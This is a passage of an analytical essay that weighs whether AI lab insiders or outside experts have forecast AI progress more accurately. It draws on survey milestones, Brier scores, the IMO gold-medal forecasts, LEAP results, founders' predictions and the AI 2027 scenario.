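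Some insiders have also kept predicting fast progress after giving up money or being willing to give it up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. Someone who only pretended to expect fast progress for the sake of their shares would have signed. OpenAI later said it would not take his shares away.

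Cases like Kokotajlo's are good evidence of sincerity, but they don't rule out selection or culture. He chose to join OpenAI, and people who leave a laboratory often keep their friends there. The public is also more likely to hear about some departures than others. *AI 155 Welcome to Recursive Self-Improvement* observes that people who resign from the leading laboratories don't make reassuring statements. An engineer who quits because general AI now seems decades away has less reason to make a statement and would get less attention for it.

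### Do warnings sell AI?

Critics argue that when AI companies warn that their product could kill everyone, they are also advertising its power. Investors may conclude that the company is close to something enormous, recruits that their work will matter, and governments that only a few careful companies should be allowed to build such systems.

Some warnings are easier to explain as marketing than others. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that it would be "hubris or insanity" to think the technology is without risk, then calls building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance. Both statements could serve as marketing. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic also asked for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. That request is harder to explain as marketing, because a pause would stop the company from selling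 better models. Critics could still say that a general pause protects whoever is ahead.

Warnings don't seem to work well as marketing to the public either. Few Americans trust AI companies to decide how the technology develops, and rogue AI was the least common fear in the Anthropic survey that The Decoder describes. Marketing also doesn't easily explain why Sam Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's survival in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed.

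Executives who warn that AI may soon become uncontrollable are probably sincere in most cases. Admitting the danger goes against their company's interest, but saying "soon" serves it, so outsiders can reasonably take the claim about danger more seriously than the claim about timing.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Information, selection, money and culture can each explain why so many people in a laboratory expect general AI soon, and probably all four contribute. When their forecasts should change depends on the cause.

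| | Better information | Selection | Financial interest | Workplace culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts on joining | Like other researchers' | Already early | Like other researchers' | Like other researchers' |
| After a year inside | Earlier | About the same | Earlier | Earlier |
| After leaving and selling all shares | About the same | About the same | Later | Gradually later |
| Predictions about the next few months | Better than outsiders' | No better | No better | No better |

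(The last entry for selection assumes that laboratories don't also attract better forecasters.)

A laboratory could test the first two rows with little effort. It could ask everyone it offers a job, including those who decline, an anonymous question about general AI, and ask again a year later. A difference between those who accept and those who decline would directly measure one part of selection. A change after a year would suggest that something inside the laboratory affects people's views, but it wouldn't show which of the three remaining causes was responsible.

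How companies spend their own money can help show whether they mean what they say. NDTV reports that Anthropic now hires a much smaller share of junior technical staff because AI agents do more of the work. If agents stop improving, the company may lack experienced engineers in a few years, so it presumably believes its own forecasts, though it could still be wrong.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let in outside evaluators, who could have an employee's access without owning shares. They offer the best test of whether insiders' forecasts reflect better information or a financial stake. If evaluators wrote down their forecasts before they arrived, and expected general AI much sooner after a few months with unreleased models, better information would be the most likely reason. The test would work best with evaluators who started out sceptical, since people who volunteer for such work probably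 already think AI is advancing quickly.

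## Whose forecasts have come closer to what happened?

Outsiders have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while founders' best-known short-term forecasts have mostly been too early. The two groups have rarely forecast the same things, so it is hard to say which has the better record.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average, as Levermore (2023) explains in an analysis of AI Impacts' 2016 survey.

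Most AI forecasts are sets of dates, so a scorer first has to work out what probability they imply on the day they are checked. In 2016 the median researcher gave AI a 10% chance of writing good code for simple algorithms within three years and a 50% chance within ten. When Levermore checked the forecasts at five and a half years, a straight line between the two points would have given 24%, but he rounded down to 10%. AI had reached the milestone, so the forecast scores 0.81 by his method and 0.58 by the straight line. He acknowledges that rounding down penalises the researchers unfairly.

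Nobody can properly score a forecast of general AI yet, because almost anything that happens before 2042 is compatible with "50% by 2042". Only the earliest part of such a forecast can be tested soon. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, their squared error will be 0.01, hardly different from the 0.0001 of a sceptic who said 1%. A founder who named 2025 has already been wrong. People who predict early dates can be proved wrong years before people who predict late ones, so today's record is bound to look worse for them, and nearer milestones allow a fairer comparison.

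### Researchers' milestones

AI Impacts asks researchers when particular tasks will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do them within a year if it chose to. Graders can only look for public demonstrations, so they probably miss some feasible tasks that nobody attempted.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared the median forecasts from 2016 and 2022 with what had happened by early 2023. The table adds forecasts from the 2023 survey, which come from averaged curves and are not exactly comparable.

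| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | 2023 forecast | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | By 2033 | 2019 |
| Write code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | By 2033 | 2022 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2023, disputed |
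| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | By 2033 | Not by early 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | Not by early 2023 |

The 2016 respondents did well overall. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, and the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner.

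But the researchers were much better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. A forecaster who gave each of the 32 milestones a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although nobody in 2016 could have known that 31% was the right figure. The researchers expected robots to fold laundry and AI to master Angry Birds well before AI could answer open questions. Levermore thinks they had some idea of which areas would progress fastest, because randomly shuffling their forecasts gave a worse score of 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average shuffle would score about 0.27 by his method.

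The score also depends on who judges whether a milestone was achieved. Alexander counts the history essay as achieved, while Levermore doesn't. Alexander counts two other milestones, transcribing accented speech and reconstructing a scene from a new angle, as achieved in one table but not in the other. If Levermore had judged those two unachieved, the researchers' score would have improved from 0.21 to 0.16, a larger change than he got by making all their forecasts 1.2 times slower or faster.

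The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than their median date, and in eight of these cases they had given less than a 10% chance of it happening so soon. Some of the nine had happened before the survey, including the poker win, so respondents may have assumed that they had misunderstood the question. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and, according to Alexander's judges, met five more milestones. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. (Alexander adds that no milestone came late, but none could have, because the earliest median date was 2024 and he was writing in 2023.)

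Alexander suspects that researchers choose a wait that sounds right for the difficulty of the problem, whatever the year. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later. If researchers say "about seven years" in every survey and the event happens seven years after one of them, their forecast in that survey will be right and their forecast in the next will be too late. This explains the good result for 2016 and the bad one for 2022 better than a sudden loss of judgement does.

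The 2023 survey may contain a larger error. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics without further human input. By September 2026 the Los Angeles Times was reporting that AI systems had solved problems that had been open for decades. If those solutions count, the milestone came about 24 years earlier than respondents expected. A strict judge could object that the survey's example was the Millennium Prize problems, seven of the most famous in mathematics, or that people had helped the systems.

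### An Olympiad gold medal at 2.3%

The clearest comparison between experts and superforecasters comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 of them forecast dangers to humanity and tried to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers.

One was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six very hard problems for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the average probability each group had given to this outcome and to the scores AI later achieved on three written tests.

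| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the IMO | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

On the medal question, the Brier scores are 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. Both are very poor, and they are close because both groups thought success very unlikely. The difference is clearer from the ratio of their probabilities. The experts gave the actual outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should now give the experts 3.7 times the weight on this kind of question. If AI had failed to win gold, the superforecasters would have gained far less, because the 97.7% probability they gave to failure was only 1.07 times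 the experts' 91.4%.

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* applies the same reasoning to a wager with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would be deadly. Yudkowsky gave the medal a 16% chance. His opponent suggested that people should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as the opponent if Yudkowsky won, and the opponent only 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky lost. These weights are consistent with the opponent having estimated the chance at about 8%. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than the average of either group in the tournament, but he too thought the medal unlikely.

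Forecasts made closer to the contest were much better. In March 2025, 15 people on the forecasting site Metaculus answered the question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* with a median date of November 2025. By that March, an AI system had already reached the silver-medal standard, so it would be unfair to compare these 15 people with the tournament's superforecasters, who had forecast earlier. Comparing a founder's forecast from last year with a researcher's from 2022 would be just as unfair.

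Some mathematicians doubted how much the 2025 results meant. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* explains that a model writing in ordinary language can produce an argument that looks logical but isn't a proof. Proof-checking software prevents this by accepting only complete and correct steps. The start-up Harmonic published checked proofs for five of the six problems, but people had to rewrite the questions for systems of this kind, which took days to answer. These doubts are about how similar the achievement was to a student's, and they don't make a forecast of 2.3% more accurate.

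Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts were too optimistic about green technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts seem to expect more change, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that AI experts understand AI's pace especially well.

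Two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend, also beat the typical individual. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than most individual forecasts, but still didn't outperform extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

### The first answers from LEAP

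LEAP has had little time to build a record, but two of its forecasts about AI's abilities already look too low.

The surveyed experts forecast that AI would score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the experts had forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute will therefore record a score of at least 33% for 2026.

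However, a reader pointed out under the institute's post that the relevant set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, but three different problems between them, so the jump from one to five overstates how far AI as a whole had advanced. Because the set is so small, GPT-5.2's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 60%. The experts' 14% is still just below that range.

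The other is for METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute dates the record of 3 hours and 6 minutes to 8 May. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of 2026 and only 18 minutes below the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every five to seven months, it would reach roughly seven to nine hours by the end of the year. The experts' forecast would be almost exactly right if progress stopped completely after May, but at anything close to the earlier pace, the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public would all be much too low.

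### Amodei, Musk and Hinton

Founders rarely give probabilities, so a Brier score is usually impossible. Judging their forecasts also means deciding what they were about.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025. Fortune (2025) took this to mean 90% of all the code anyone produces. Amodei added, less firmly, that AI might be writing essentially all code within twelve months, or by March 2026.

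*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reads Amodei's forecast charitably, as applying only to Anthropic. Seven months after making it, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, roughly that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, but Redwood doubted it. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, also grades the forecast false and rejects the number of lines as a relevant measure. A programmer might accept 900 lines of routine tests from an AI and then spend the rest of the day writing 100 difficult lines. AI would have written 90% of the code but done much less than 90% of the work.

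Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judges Amodei's forecast more favorably. The technology blog's writer had saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but in March 2026 thought that AI might well be writing 90% or more of new lines of code. The post gives no measurement to support this. If this is right, Amodei was up to six months too early about lines of code, a small error compared with those of the researchers in 2022. But he was wrong if he meant that AI would do nearly all of a programmer's work.

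In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Taylor calls this forecast mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. A system can beat nearly everyone at mathematics and still fail at tasks that a child finds easy. Musk has since said that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure". If it doesn't, his forecast, taken at 100%, would get the worst possible Brier score, 1.

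Geoffrey Hinton's best-known failed forecast was about radiologists. In 2016 he said that people should stop training them because AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire them. Hinton's pioneering work on AI gave him no special knowledge of what radiologists do. AI has become good at finding particular problems in scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors, examine patients and take responsibility for diagnoses.

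These three men are famous partly for bold statements, so their forecasts can't be treated as typical of insiders. Taylor found that most of the forecasts for 2025 in her collection had overestimated AI, but she warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot of AI. Some sceptics did well, including Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor herself had underestimated how soon language models would solve one kind of word puzzle.

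### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to grade than most insiders' forecasts because it contains many numbers. It describes month by month how AI might come to automate AI research. One of its main authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, something the AI 2027 scenario placed two years after publication would take about three. That is a real error, but far smaller than expecting a medal in a decade or more when it is three years away. The project graded its own predictions, which could have made it generous, though the result it published was unflattering.

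AI fell furthest short of the forecast in how much it speeds up programmers and researchers. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project explains that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR hadn't yet published a study in which AI tools slowed developers down. The project thought that by late 2025 the speed-up had reached roughly the level it had estimated for early that year. It had overestimated the starting speed-up, which is a different mistake from expecting AI to improve too fast.

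A commenter at Second Thoughts, apparently one of the scenario's authors, reports that the leading companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario and that their valuations were about on track.

In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo also wrote a forecast of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, but lists some errors. The United States restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half earlier than he had predicted, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't come. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, the record suggests that Kokotajlo's early dates don't come only from working at a laboratory.

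### Why a forecast can move later

Forecasters on Metaculus have long been predicting when "weakly general AI" will arrive. Alexander says this would require one system to pass a school exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and convince judges that it is human. The median forecast moved later between 2025 and 2026, even though AI improved a great deal in that time. In July 2026 it stood at August 2028.

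Part of such a shift can happen without anyone becoming more pessimistic. If a forecaster gives a 25% chance to each year from 2025 to 2028, the median is the end of 2026. If 2025 passes without the event, the three remaining years get a third each and the median moves to the middle of 2027, even though the forecaster has learned only that the event didn't happen in 2025.

The question also depends on whether someone puts one system through all the tests, not just on ability, and companies may see little reason to build a chatbot that pretends to be human. A later date could therefore reflect doubts about whether anyone will run the tests.

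Metaculus has a reasonable record on AI, though a weaker one than on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 settled yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 points on AI. The AI margin is 70% of the overall margin, though Alexander describes it as about half. The AI questions may also have been harder.

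### Too slow on tests, too fast on the economy?

The record only partly supports the idea that outsiders underestimate what AI can do on tests and insiders overestimate how quickly it will change work and the economy.

The researchers surveyed in 2022, both groups in the persuasion tournament and LEAP's experts all underestimated how well AI would do on tests. But the researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about games and robots, and the forecasters Epoch AI studied predicted better test results for 2025 than AI achieved. One forecast in Taylor's collection predicted a score of 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam by the end of that year, but the best score was 37.2%.

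On work and the economy, Hinton expected AI to change radiologists' work sooner than it did, Amodei probably made the same mistake about programming, and *AI 2027* overestimated how quickly AI would become more helpful to programmers. But it underestimated how quickly AI revenue would grow. Revenue can grow faster than the work AI does because companies can pay for AI that they expect to be useful later.

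Forecasters' general outlook on AI may explain these errors better than where they work. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later. If so, optimists about AI would usually predict progress that is too fast and sceptics progress that is too slow, whether or not they work in a laboratory. Insiders would overestimate progress more often simply because more of them are optimists.

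The comparison also has a basic flaw. Researchers mostly answered survey questions about tests, where a sceptic can be badly wrong within months, while founders mostly made public remarks about programming, jobs and superintelligence. Their errors may differ as much because of what they were forecasting as because of who they are.

### From test scores to general AI

When forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on a test, they have reason to expect general AI somewhat sooner, but how much sooner depends on how closely the test resembles the work general AI would have to do. Olympiad problems have known answers and a strong student can solve them in hours, whereas a mathematician doing research may not know which question is worth asking and may work on it for years. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* similarly distinguished results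 that would generate hype from results that would reveal something new.

People who forecast the same test scores can therefore disagree about general AI. Epoch AI gives Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and the company Mechanize as an example. They disagree mainly about how much rising scores reflect progress towards general AI. Evidence that scores are rising quickly won't change the mind of someone who already expected that.

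Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. The forecaster thinks an AI was 90% likely to win an Olympiad medal by 2025 if general AI is that close, and 60% likely if it isn't. The medal should then raise the forecast only to 27%. If the forecaster had thought the medal just 10% likely if general AI isn't that close, the forecast should rise to 69%. Superforecasters who gave the medal a 2.3% chance must have thought it very unlikely in either case, so they have good reason to doubt their picture of AI progress and to reconsider their later dates for general AI.

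The same caution applies to failures. AI was unable to win at Angry Birds for a long time, but this was a poor predictor of how well it would write software.

### What the record leaves out about control

In the persuasion tournament, the correlations between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their worry about long-term dangers were all close to zero, so there is no sign yet that better forecasters agree with either side about the risk from AI. The questions with known answers covered subjects such as test scores, clean energy and nuclear weapons, but not whether people could correct or stop an AI system.

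The absence of a catastrophe so far is also very weak evidence about whose forecasts are better. In the institute's 2023 project, the typical concerned participant gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and the typical sceptic gave it 0.12%. If the concerned participant spread that risk evenly over the years, they would expect the first three to pass safely with a probability of about 99.2%, compared with almost 100% for the sceptic. Three safe years should therefore raise the odds that the sceptic is right, rather than the concerned participant, by less than 1%. The shift would be even smaller if the concerned participant expected most of the danger to come after general AI.

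Another reason forecasts of dangerous abilities are hard to grade is that a system can have such an ability for months before anyone uses it or finds it in a test. In 2025 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AI capable of causing billions of dollars of damage or hundreds of deaths would probably arrive that year. Taylor grades this as likely false because she saw no strong sign of it. Even a correct forecast of that ability would not show whether the system would follow its developers' instructions.
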